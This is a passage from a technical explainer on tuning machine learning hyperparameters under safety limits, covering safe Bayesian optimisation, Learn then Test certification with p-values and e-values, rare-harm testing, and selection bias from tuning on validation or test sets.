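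A more serious difficulty is that the best settings often only just meet the limit, according to the monograph. If the measured miss rate is exactly at the limit, the true rate could easily be above it. Developers can leave room for error by tuning to a stricter limit than the requirement. They can also use the search to find candidate settings and then test those separately, as Farzaneh and Simeone do.

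### Stopping poor trials early

Successive halving saves time by stopping the least promising trials early. A program might start with 81 random settings, train a model with each for one pass through the data, and keep the best 27. It trains those to a total of 3 passes and keeps the best 9, then trains these to 9 passes and keeps 3. It trains those three to 27 passes and continues only the best one to the full 81. This takes 297 passes in total, compared with 6,561 to train all 81 models fully.

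The surviving model did best at each comparison, but an eliminated model might have overtaken it with more training. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) measures how often early rankings go wrong when comparing learning algorithms on growing amounts of training data. In the group of algorithms whose learning curves often crossed, successive halving that started with 16 training examples failed to select either of the two best algorithms in about 80% of cases. Sixteen examples is an extremely early start, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to typical performance. Hyperband, a related method, reduces the risk by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets, including one run that trains all its settings in full.

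Programs often rank the models by average validation loss, which is also a problem when there is a safety limit. If the developers check the miss rate only at the end, the program may already have dropped every setting that would have met the limit. It is also hard to tell from a small early stage how a model handles rare hazards. If 1 image in 500 shows a hazard, a first stage that trains on 1,000 images will include about two images with hazards.

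### Choosing among Pareto-optimal models

Developers who care about several measures can search for a set of models with different trade-offs instead of a single best model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other candidate dominates are called Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

In the earlier example with a 5% limit on misses, candidates A (2% misses, 10% false alarms), B (6% and 3%) and C (4% and 6%) are all Pareto optimal, even though B breaks the limit. A fourth candidate with 5% misses and 7% false alarms would meet the limit, but C dominates it, so the developers could drop it.

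A weighted-sum search can miss part of the front. In that example, a weight between 1.5 and 2 on the miss rate selected C. If C's false alarm rate were 7% instead of 6%, C would still be Pareto optimal, but no weight would select it, because it would beat A only with a weight below 1.5 and B only with a weight above 2. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) states that averaging the measures works only when the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents like this one.

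Once the limit has removed B, the developers must choose between A and C. A misses two fewer hazards in every 100, while C raises four fewer false alarms in every 100 harmless cases. The validation scores cannot show which is better, because that depends on how common hazards are and how much harm each error does. Some teams look for the "knee" of the front, beyond which a small gain on one measure means a large loss on the other. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes 16 searches across four datasets for models that are both accurate and fast, with the final setting picked by hand near the knee of each front. This is reasonable when the choice is between a slower simulation and a slightly less accurate one, but it is a weak basis for a safety decision because the shape of the front contains no information about injuries.

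Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, searched for trade-offs in systems that look up documents and use a language model to answer questions from them. They tuned choices such as the language model and its temperature for cost, response time, helpfulness and safety. "Safety" meant a low risk of false statements. A tool from Trustwise AI, which employs several members of the team, split each answer into separate claims, checked each claim against the retrieved documents, and gave a score from 0 to 100. Bayesian optimisation found a significantly better Pareto front than baselines including random choice on one financial and one medical task.

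The team warn that the best configuration for one task may not suit another, so the medical system would need its own search. They also set aside test questions, but their published procedure uses the results on those questions to choose the final configuration, so a safety assessor could not treat its test scores as an independent check.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched over both hyperparameters and system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. For a small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, they significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses while making answers more relevant, with a large effect on both measures. Among the hyperparameters they explored, encouraging more repetition helped most. Few people would have guessed that, which is an argument for automated search. But a developer who cannot explain why repetition reduces harm has little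 reason to expect the same result with a different model.

### When a trial can cause harm

A trial of a bad setting can harm people if it runs on a moving car or a chemical reactor, but not if it runs on recorded data. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) distinguishes constrained search, in which only the final setting has to meet the limits, from safe search, in which every trial has to meet them with high probability.

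SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, is the best-known method of safe search. It starts from at least one setting that the developers already know to be safe. In an invented example, they tune how strongly a car corrects its steering, and the car must never drift more than 30 cm from the centre of its lane. At a strength of 1.0 it drifts 15 cm. The program then works as follows:

1. It fits a surrogate to the results and calculates a range that should contain the drift at each untried strength. At 1.2 the range is 12 to 24 cm, and at 1.5 it is 13 to 37 cm.
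2. It counts a strength as safe only if the whole range is within the limit, so it may try 1.2 but not 1.5.
3. It picks a safe strength that could turn out to be the best, or one that could show further strengths to be safe.
4. It adds the result and recalculates. If the car drifts 17 cm at 1.2, the range at 1.5 might narrow to 15 to 29 cm, and the program may then try 1.5.

The guarantee depends on how sharply the drift can change from one strength to the next. If the car suddenly starts to swerve at a strength of 1.4, results from 1.0 and 1.2 may give no warning. SafeOpt therefore requires an upper bound on a norm of the unknown function, which limits how irregular the function can be. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that setting this bound too high makes the search overcautious and setting it too low can lead to unsafe trials.

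*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they reasonably know about a system. A very cautious guess can leave the search stuck at its starting point. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type methods while they rely on such a bound. One alternative uses a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall, and engineers have applied it to automotive steering controllers. An engineer may find it easier to judge how much the drift can change per unit of steering strength, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers this limit similarly hard to estimate. That paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting method, under assumptions of its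 own.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations caused by wrong hyperparameters in the surrogate itself. A team that uses safe search to justify a tuned value therefore has to justify the surrogate's hyperparameters as well.

Safe search has reduced or eliminated violations in experiments where its assumptions suited the problem. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) compares several methods on a grid of 625 settings. Each method ran five times for 500 iterations, starting from a different set of 5 initial points each time. Three methods that restricted their trials to a calculated safe set never broke the limit. A method that estimated where the limit lay, but didn't restrict its trials this way, broke it at every setting it tested. These settings were for a manufacturing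 process, not a machine learning model, and five runs on one problem cannot show how the methods would perform with a wrong bound. In tuning isotope separation, safe search reduced violations by about 80%, according to the bioprocess paper, which suggests that some trials still broke the limits.

Safe search can also miss better safe settings if unsafe ones separate them from the starting point. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns antennas in mobile networks, reports that its method can find only the best setting reachable from the initial safe set. The method uses experience from other antennas to choose that set. For many machine learning components, developers can avoid the problem by tuning first on recorded data or in simulation, leaving only small adjustments for the real system.

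### Justifying the range, the budget and the stopping rule

When no candidate meets the requirements, the search may have missed safe settings, so it makes sense to check the search before going back to the data or changing the requirements.

The search range may be too narrow to include the best value. A search over miss weights from 1 to 10 cannot find a model that needs a weight of 19. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, the developers should extend the range and search again, or explain why they can't. The sampling scale also affects which values are tried. If the developers draw learning rates uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.1, about 90% of the draws will be above 0.01. If they draw uniformly on a logarithmic scale, only about a quarter will be above 0.01, so the search will try more small values.

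Developers can also exclude safe settings by fixing a hyperparameter before the search begins. The monograph describes a simple sentiment classifier that performed well partly because the search covered how to turn text into features, which other researchers had fixed in advance. A team that fixes such a choice should record why, since the search won't test the alternatives, however many trials it runs.

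*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that random search has no natural end, so developers have to decide how many trials to run. They can use the formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which gives the chance that at least one of n random draws lands in a region covering a fraction q of the search space. They set q to the size of the smallest safe region they want to be able to find, then choose n according to how sure they want to be of finding it. The formula also helps to interpret a failed search. If safe settings made up 5% or more of the search space, 60 random draws would miss them all less than 5% of the time. A team that finds none in 60 draws can therefore say that safe settings probably make up less than 5% of the space, provided its validation data are good enough to identify a safe setting. This calculation does not apply to grid search or Bayesian optimisation, because their trials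 are not independent draws. Running more trials also gives unsafe settings more chances to pass by luck.

Because training is partly random, one failed run does not prove that a setting is unsafe. Developers can rerun the settings that came close to the limit with new random seeds and report all the results, not just the best. To check early stopping, they can fully train a few of the settings it eliminated. If any of them meets the safety limit and beats the setting that was kept, the first stage was too short or ranked the models by the wrong measure.

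## How can a chosen setting carry a statistical guarantee?

A search tends to pick settings that were lucky on the validation data, so their true risk may be higher than it appears. Developers can guard against this by taking a list of settings from the search and testing each one on calibration data, which are labelled cases held back from both training and the search. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this check into a procedure with a known error rate. The procedure works with any trained model because it uses only the losses on the calibration cases. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it can also handle several hyperparameters at once, and risks that rise and fall as a hyperparameter changes.

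### The steps of Learn then Test

The procedure begins by assuming that every setting is unsafe, and certifies a setting only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption. "Unsafe" means that the true risk R(λ) is above the limit α. The true risk is the average loss over the whole distribution of cases the model could face, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines it, and no finite test can measure it exactly. The steps are:

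1. Fix the trained model, the list of settings, the limit α and the error probability δ before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, state the hypothesis that R(λ) > α.
3. Run the setting on the n calibration cases, calculate its average loss R̂, and convert this into a p-value.
4. Correct for the number of settings, and certify those with small enough p-values.
5. Choose the most useful certified setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms. If no setting passes, certify none.

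A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that is rarely small when the hypothesis is true. For an unsafe setting, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, and the same holds for any other level. When every loss lies between 0 and 1 and R̂ is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

The inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent losses falls t or more below its true value to exp(−2nt²). If the true risk is above α, the observed risk R̂ is more than α − R̂ below it, so substituting α − R̂ for t gives p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²). If R̂ is at or above α, p is 1.

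Suppose a team wants a miss rate of at most 5%, accepts a 5% chance of certifying an unsafe setting, and observes a miss rate of 2%. With α = 0.05 and R̂ = 0.02, the p-value is exp(−0.0018n), which falls below 0.05 once n reaches 1,665. All of these cases must contain a hazard, so if 1 image in 100 shows one, the team needs about 166,500 images from ordinary use.

That number is enough for one setting that the team fixed in advance. But if the team tested 20 unsafe settings, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that at least one unsafe setting passes is then at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%. This holds even if the results are correlated, as they usually are when all the settings run on the same cases.

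With an observed risk of 2%, the p-value falls to 0.0025 at 3,329 cases. Testing 20 settings therefore takes twice as many cases as testing one, and testing 400 takes only three times as many. A team should still plan for more cases than these minimums, because a setting with a true miss rate of 2% will have an observed rate above 2% about half the time and then fail the test.

### What the guarantee means

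The procedure guarantees that

P(every certified setting has R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random draw of calibration cases. If the team repeated the procedure many times with fresh calibration data, at most 5% of the repetitions would certify an unsafe setting. Because the guarantee covers all the certified settings together, the team can compare them on the same data and pick whichever it prefers.

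A certificate does not mean that the certified setting has a 95% chance of being safe. A company that runs the procedure on 100 unsafe models may get about five certificates, all of them wrong. Farzaneh and Simeone add that the guarantee does not make the setting optimal, rule out failures or ensure equal performance in all conditions. With a 5% limit, a certified detector may still miss 1 hazard in 20.

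Much of the protection from Learn then Test can come from runs in which it certifies nothing. In one experiment, Farzaneh and Simeone trained 12 classifiers to recognise types of clothing in small images, with an error limit of 20% and δ = 0.2. Over 100 random splits of the data, the classifier with the lowest observed error exceeded the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for Learn then Test. Their version of Learn then Test also picked the classifier with the lowest observed error, but only from those it had certified. Under the Hoeffding test, a lower observed error always gives a lower p-value, so if any classifier passes, the one with the lowest error does too. On the same calibration data, the two methods must therefore pick the same classifier unless Learn then Test certifies none. So unless the methods ran under different conditions, the improvement came from runs in which no classifier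 was certified. Farzaneh and Simeone do not report how many such runs there were, so it is unclear how often a developer would have been left without a usable classifier.

### Certifying settings with fewer cases

The Hoeffding test needs many cases because it uses only the range of the losses. If every case is either a miss or a detection, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the team can calculate an exact p-value. It is the probability of seeing S or fewer misses in n cases if the true miss rate were α:

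p = Σ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to j = S.

With 4 misses in 200 cases, p is about 0.026, so a single setting passes with 200 cases instead of 1,665.

Some losses take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to outline. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of two p-values that are usually tighter than Hoeffding's simple formula. One of them is exp(−nh), where

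h = R̂ ln(R̂/α) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − α)).

The following table gives the number of cases for an observed risk of 2%, with α and δ both 0.05.

| Test | One setting | 20 settings, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,665 | 3,329 |
| exp(−nh) | 247 | 494 |
| Exact binomial | 200 (4 misses) | 400 (8 misses) |

For a miss rate, the choice of test affects how much data is needed more than the number of settings does. That choice can change the data requirement eightfold, but a team that reports only "certified by Learn then Test" does not say which test it used.

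Developers can also use fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ among the settings. They order the settings from most to least likely to be safe, without using the calibration data. They then test each setting in turn at the full δ and stop at the first one that fails. They can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

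Detection thresholds have a natural order, because a lower threshold never misses more hazards than a higher one. Suppose a team tests 20 thresholds on 1,665 cases, and the lowest five have observed miss rates of 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.4%, 1.9% and 2.6%. At the full δ, a threshold passes the Hoeffding test if its observed miss rate is at most 2.0%, so the team can certify the lowest four and use the highest of them, which gives the fewest false alarms. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would drop to about 0.76%, and only the lowest threshold would pass.

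If the settings are poorly ordered, the first may fail, and the team then certifies nothing, however safe the others are. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the sequence and dividing δ among them, which gives each test a larger share of δ than dividing it among all the settings.

### Limits on bad cases and on several risks

Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a scheduler, a program that shares a base station's radio capacity among its users, by choosing from 256 settings. The settings chosen by conventional selection exceeded a 10-millisecond limit on average delay in 66% of 100 data splits, while those chosen by Learn then Test never did. However, a setting can meet a limit on average delay and still deliver many packets late. In the run they examined more closely, the setting chosen by Learn then Test delivered more than 10% of packets late.

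They then used quantile control to require that at least 90% of packets arrive within 10 milliseconds. From the calibration data, the program calculates an upper confidence bound on the 90th percentile of the delay. The p-value is the smallest error probability at which this bound is at most 10 milliseconds. The setting they chose this way met the 90% requirement and also had a lower average delay.

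For a limit like this, a team can also count each packet as 1 if it is late and 0 otherwise, require an average of at most 0.1, and check that requirement with the binomial test. Neither version limits how late the other 10% of packets can be. A braking system would need a far higher percentile, and therefore more data.

A setting may have to meet several limits, such as one on misses and one on false alarms. The team calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the largest. An unsafe setting breaks at least one limit, and its p-value for that limit is rarely small, so the largest is rarely small either. The team therefore does not have to divide δ among the limits.

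When there are many candidates, correcting for all of them can leave few certified settings to choose from. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) reduces the number of tests by dividing the calibration data into two parts. Developers use one part to find and order the settings that appear to be Pareto optimal. They then run fixed-sequence testing on the other part, which had no influence on the order. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the final test. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the method to locating multiple sound sources.

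Farzaneh and Simeone tried Pareto testing on the scheduler with two classes of traffic. Average delay had to stay within 10 milliseconds for the priority class and 12 for the other. Settings certified only for the priority class broke the other class's limit in 83% of runs, and settings certified only for the other class broke the priority limit in 87%. Pareto testing controlled both. The experiment shows the danger of leaving out a limit, but it does not show that Pareto testing is better than ordinary Learn then Test with the combined p-value, because it did not include that method.

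### Selecting a prompt

Farzaneh and Simeone also report an experiment on choosing a prompt template, the fixed instruction that precedes each input to a language model. The model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative with an error rate of at most 20%. A larger model wrote 100 candidate templates. The team wanted the shortest template that passed, because providers often charge by the length of the text.

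The experiment used an extension of Pareto testing that arranges the templates in a graph instead of a single line. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of templates and predicted which was more likely to produce a correct answer. The program built the graph from these predictions and the templates' results on 1,000 labelled reviews, placing the templates that seemed most reliable at the top. It then tested the templates from the top down on another 1,000 reviews. If a template failed, the program dropped it and every template below it on that branch, but could continue along other branches.

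Over 100 data splits, this method consistently found shorter templates than Learn then Test or ordinary Pareto testing. If GPT-4 Turbo gave bad advice, the search would be less efficient, but the error control would still be valid because the final tests use separate data.

However, the method gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe settings among the certified ones, and the experiment set the limit at 10%. Suppose the program always certifies 20 templates, two of them unsafe. It meets the 10% target, but if one of the two is always the shortest, a team that deploys the shortest certified template will deploy an unsafe one every time. This is plausible because Farzaneh and Simeone expect shorter templates to be less reliable. A team that needs a guarantee for the template it deploys should control the chance of certifying any unsafe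 template, as Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing do, or test its final choice again on fresh data.

### Testing in rounds

Ordinary Learn then Test runs every setting on all the calibration cases. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) points out that this can take a lot of computation and that discarding weak settings early would help. But a p-value is valid only for a number of cases fixed in advance. If a team recalculates it after every case and stops as soon as it falls to 0.05, an unsafe setting gets many chances to pass by luck.

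An e-value allows repeated checks. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the setting is unsafe. *Conformal Calibration* explains the idea with a roulette wheel: if a player can make money on average, the wheel is not fair. Here the bet is against the hypothesis that the setting is unsafe. It starts with a stake of 1, and each calibration case multiplies the stake by

1 + μ(α − loss),

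where μ is the size of the bet, chosen before that case and less than 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and μ = 0.6, each detection multiplies the stake by 1.03 and each miss by 0.43. If the true miss rate is above 5%, the stake shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ = 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every case and certify the setting once the stake reaches 20. This takes 102 detections in a row, or roughly 250 cases if the true miss rate is 2%. For 20 settings with a Bonferroni correction, the stake must reach 400.

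The guarantee still holds if testing stops early, so a program can concentrate on promising settings. Farzaneh and Simeone tested this on 20 scheduler settings, with up to 2,000 simulated episodes per run, and averaged the results over 200 runs. Their best version spent three-quarters of its trials on the uncertified setting with the largest stake and chose the rest at random. With the Bonferroni correction, it needed about 335 episodes to find half as many reliable settings as purely random choice found in 2,000. When they controlled only the false discovery rate, it needed about 150. Reducing the number of trials matters most when each one occupies a robot or puts someone at risk.

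E-values also make it easy to combine independent evidence. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone, two laboratories test the same hypothesis and obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither reaches 20, but their product, about 63.5, does. The product of two p-values is not, in general, a valid p-value.

### Using automatic labels

Labelling can cost more than running the model, especially when experts have to read long answers. An automatic evaluator, often another language model, can label many more cases, but its errors may be systematic. If it misses a certain kind of harmful answer, using it to label more answers will not correct the bias.

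Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of true labels to estimate and remove this bias. Suppose the evaluator marks 4% of a large set of answers as harmful. On a smaller set that people have also labelled, it marks 4.5% and they mark 6%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (6% − 4.5%) = 5.5%. This estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is poor, but a poor evaluator can make it less precise than the human labels alone. A refined method starts with several degrees of reliance on the evaluator and, as labelled cases come in, gives more weight to those that produce stronger evidence.

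Farzaneh and Simeone compared these methods on 20 scheduler settings, 16 of which were reliable. With 80 true labels, testing with the corrected automatic labels certified 94% of the reliable settings, while testing with true labels alone certified 59%. Even with 2,000 true labels, testing without the evaluator certified fewer than 80%. None of the methods certified an unsafe setting in the experiment.

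A real evaluator would probably provide smaller gains, because the one in the experiment was artificial. Farzaneh and Simeone built each of its scores by adding the setting's true risk, a small bias, and 90% of the difference between the case's actual loss and that risk. After correction, each observation was a mixture of 10% actual loss and 90% true risk, the quantity being tested. A language model that judges harmful answers has no access to the true risk. The experiment shows that an excellent evaluator can save many labels, but not how many an ordinary one would save.

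### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires calibration cases that are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle in use. Consecutive video frames are rarely independent. If 1,665 frames come from clips of about 50 nearly identical frames each, the team has closer to 33 independent cases than 1,665. The team could instead treat each clip as one case and measure its loss as, for example, the share of frames in which the detector missed the hazard.

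The cases must also be representative, so verification data that include extra difficult cases are unsuitable. But a guarantee based on representative data covers only the average over all conditions. Testing the stop-sign detector separately in each of its 1,728 combinations of conditions would take about 2.9 million cases, at 1,665 per combination. The guarantee may also no longer hold if conditions change after calibration, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. Farzaneh and Simeone list such distribution shift as an open problem for all the methods they describe.

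The Hoeffding test requires a bounded loss. A team can divide a cost between 0 and 100 by 100, but accident costs may have no clear maximum. Suppose the average cost must be at most 5 and the observed average is 2. If costs are capped at 100, testing one setting takes 1,665 cases. Raising the cap to 1,000 increases this to 166,430, even if no case ever costs that much. A low cap reduces the number of cases needed, but it counts a disaster as no worse than a moderate accident. For unbounded losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a test based on the central limit theorem, but it is only approximate for any finite sample.

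The quantity must also have a valid test. The formulas above apply to averages of losses on separate cases. They do not cover mean average precision, which Paterson and colleagues use for the stop-sign detector, because it is not such an average. A team would need another test for it, or could certify the miss rate and false detection rate instead.

Finally, a team must choose its candidate settings before calibration. If it sees that all 20 settings failed, adds another and tests it on the same data, the correction for 20 settings does not account for the extra test. Even with fresh data each time, a team that makes ten independent attempts at δ = 0.05, each with only unsafe settings, has up to about a 40% chance of obtaining at least one false certificate. Planning for ten attempts and using δ = 0.005 in each keeps that chance within 5%.

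### The limit for rare harms

Even if a model never fails in testing, its true failure rate remains uncertain. With zero failures in n cases, the binomial p-value for the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least α is (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So 300 cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails.

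The Hoeffding test would need about 1.5 trillion cases for the same limit, so it is useless for rare harms. Betting does not solve the problem either. With α at one in a million, each success can raise the stake by only about one part in a million, so reaching 20 still takes three million successes.

Pai's example limited missed airport signs to 2 in 10,000. Testing this directly would take about 15,000 signs without a miss, or 180,000 images at 12 per sign. Pai's lower figure of 26,393 images relied on misses being independent. The motorway requirement was less than one failure in 100 million hours. Testing that directly would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car.

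Engineers can make such limits testable by dividing the hazard into steps. Suppose a car meets a partly hidden cyclist once in 1,000 hours, and the requirement allows one missed cyclist per million hours. The detector can then miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these cyclists, and about 3,000 encounters without a miss would support that limit. The team still has to show that these encounters are as rare as it assumed, and that the 3,000 it tested resemble those on the road.

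## Why can a tuned setting look safer than it is?

Suppose a detector may miss at most 2% of hazards, and a team has fifty candidate models that all have a true miss rate of 3%, so none meets the limit. The team tests each candidate on a separate set of 1,000 cases that each contain a hazard. A candidate misses 30 on average, but chance typically moves the count up or down by five or six. The lowest of the fifty counts will on average be between 18 and 19, a miss rate of about 1.9%. A single candidate has only about a 3% chance of scoring 2% or better, but the chance that at least one of the fifty does so is about 80%. If released, the model with the best score will still miss about 30 of every 1,000 hazards.

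Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. Each score is a fair estimate for its own candidate, but the lowest score is not a fair estimate for the winner, because the team picked that candidate partly for its luck. If R̂(λ) is the observed risk of setting λ, then

E[min R̂(λ)] ≤ min E[R̂(λ)],

where both minimums run over the settings tested. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gives the same inequality for the largest observed improvement, and notes that the gap between the two sides can grow with the number of candidates and the amount of tuning.

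Teams usually run all their candidates on the same cases, which reduces the bias because the candidates tend to miss the same hazards and their miss counts rise and fall together. If any two of the fifty candidates share about three-quarters of their misses, the lowest measured miss rate will average about 2.4% instead of 1.9%, and the chance that at least one candidate appears to meet the limit drops from 80% to between 20% and 25%. But if the shared cases happen to be easy, all fifty measured rates will be too low, and comparing the candidates with each other will not reveal the error.

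### Overfitting to validation data

A search program can make the bias worse, because each validation result affects which setting it tries next. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using an artificial problem for which they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on every sample, one step at a time. The program minimised the error from four-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into four parts, trains on three, measures the error on the fourth, and averages the four errors obtained by leaving out each part in turn.

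The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but on average the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the program had begun to fit chance features of the 64 cases. The type of model did not cause the rise. When Cawley and Talbot trained it on 4,096 cases and tuned it against the true error, it got 12.5% of cases wrong, close to the lowest possible rate of about 12.4%.

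Some researchers argue that when developers choose between settings, a low-noise estimate of the error rate matters at least as much as an unbiased one. An estimate that is always one percentage point too low still ranks the settings correctly, while a noisy estimate can rank them wrongly even if it is right on average. But a safety limit requires more than a correct ranking, because a model that should fail can pass if its estimated error rate is one point too low.

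Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often the problem occurs in practice. They trace the observation back to a 1997 paper by Ng. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the final leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader during the search. Relative overtuning is that difference divided by the largest improvement in true error that any leader made over the starting setting. For example, if the starting setting has a true error of 10%, an early leader has 6% and the final one has 7%, overtuning is 1 percentage point and relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the starting one.

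Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven published studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test result by less than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning that the final test result was worse than the starting one. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs, and more than 15% ended up worse than they started.

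They then examined 14,400 runs from one of these studies, each of which tried 500 random settings. The odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 cases than with 500, and about 38% lower with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set. The type of model mattered more than either. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

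Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation require training 25 models per setting instead of one, so a search over 60 settings takes 1,500 training runs. Remedies that need less computation were less effective. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly. Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which keeping a separate set of cases for the final choice made the results worse, because it left less data for the search.

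The reported error can be inaccurate even when overtuning is low. The fifty candidates in the example are equally good, so there is no overtuning, yet the winner's reported miss rate is 1.1 points too low. Schneider and colleagues call the difference between true and validation error meta-overfitting. They do not consider it central to tuning, because validation errors mainly serve to rank settings. But for a team that has to show that a miss rate is below 2%, this difference matters most.

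Nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate. Developers set aside one part of the data, run the entire tuning procedure on the rest, and test the resulting model on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part. A search over 60 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 300 training runs, and repeating it in five outer rounds raises the total to 1,500. Each round may select a different setting, so the result measures the tuning procedure rather than the model the team will release. A safety case concerns that one model, which still needs its own test on data not used for tuning.

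### Tuning on the test set

A test set is the data developers use to report a model's final performance. Textbooks forbid tuning on it, but many developers do. The official example for training image classifiers with PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps the version of the model that scores best on the same images used to report the result.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates results on five benchmarks, with eight model designs on each. They ran each design 30 times, each time with a new division of the data and 30 random settings, for 36,000 trained models in all. In each run they picked one setting by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set. The table gives the results for three of the benchmarks, with ranges across the eight designs in percentage points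 of accuracy. The run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of test accuracy when they tuned on validation data.

| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Run-to-run variation | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |

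The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but usually smaller than the variation between runs. When there was no gain, the two methods had nearly always picked the same setting. Tuning on the test set barely changed the ranking of the designs. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and on two of them one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. When Fregonara and colleagues retested the selected CIFAR-10 settings on a separate set of 2,000 similar images, the settings picked by the two methods performed about equally well, so the apparent gain did not carry over to new data.

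They say the effect is small because models from one search make similar predictions, much as in the example of the fifty candidates, so 30 trials provide far fewer than 30 independent chances of a lucky score. They conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they openly report doing so.

### Small biases and tight limits

That conclusion is reasonable for a leaderboard, where everyone gains about the same amount and the order stays the same, but not for a safety limit, which is an absolute number. The best CIFAR-10 design had an error rate of 4.64% when tuned on validation data and 4.53% when tuned on the test set. If the limit were 4.6%, the design would pass only when tuned on the test set. Such close cases are likely, because a search under a constraint often ends at settings that only just meet the limit.

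The bias also grows when there are few test cases, and hazards are rare. With 10,000 hazardous cases per candidate instead of 1,000, the best of the fifty candidates would have a measured miss rate of about 2.6% on average, much closer to the true 3%. With only 100 cases each, there is a 91% chance that at least one candidate would have no misses. Fregonara and colleagues found a similar pattern in their language tasks, which had small test sets. In those tasks, the validation and test data agreed less often on the best setting, and the gain was larger relative to the variation between runs.

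Their experiment may also understate the bias in a long development project. It used random search, and they warn that Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could overfit more. It also didn't measure the effect of many teams reusing one test set for years. But if a model's true miss rate is 1% and the limit is 2%, a bias of 0.1 percentage points makes no difference. A team can judge whether the bias matters by comparing its likely size with the distance to the limit.

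A locked verification set removes the bias caused by selection, because nobody chose the model for its score on those cases. In the opening example, the winning candidate has only about a 3% chance of passing a second test on 1,000 new cases. The main difficulty is collecting rare cases that the developers can't use to improve the model. If the model fails and they adjust it in response, they need a new set for the next test.

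### Variation between random seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, including the model's initial weights and often the order in which the model sees the training examples. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Picard that tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Results varied little on average, but it was easy to find a seed that did much better or worse than most.

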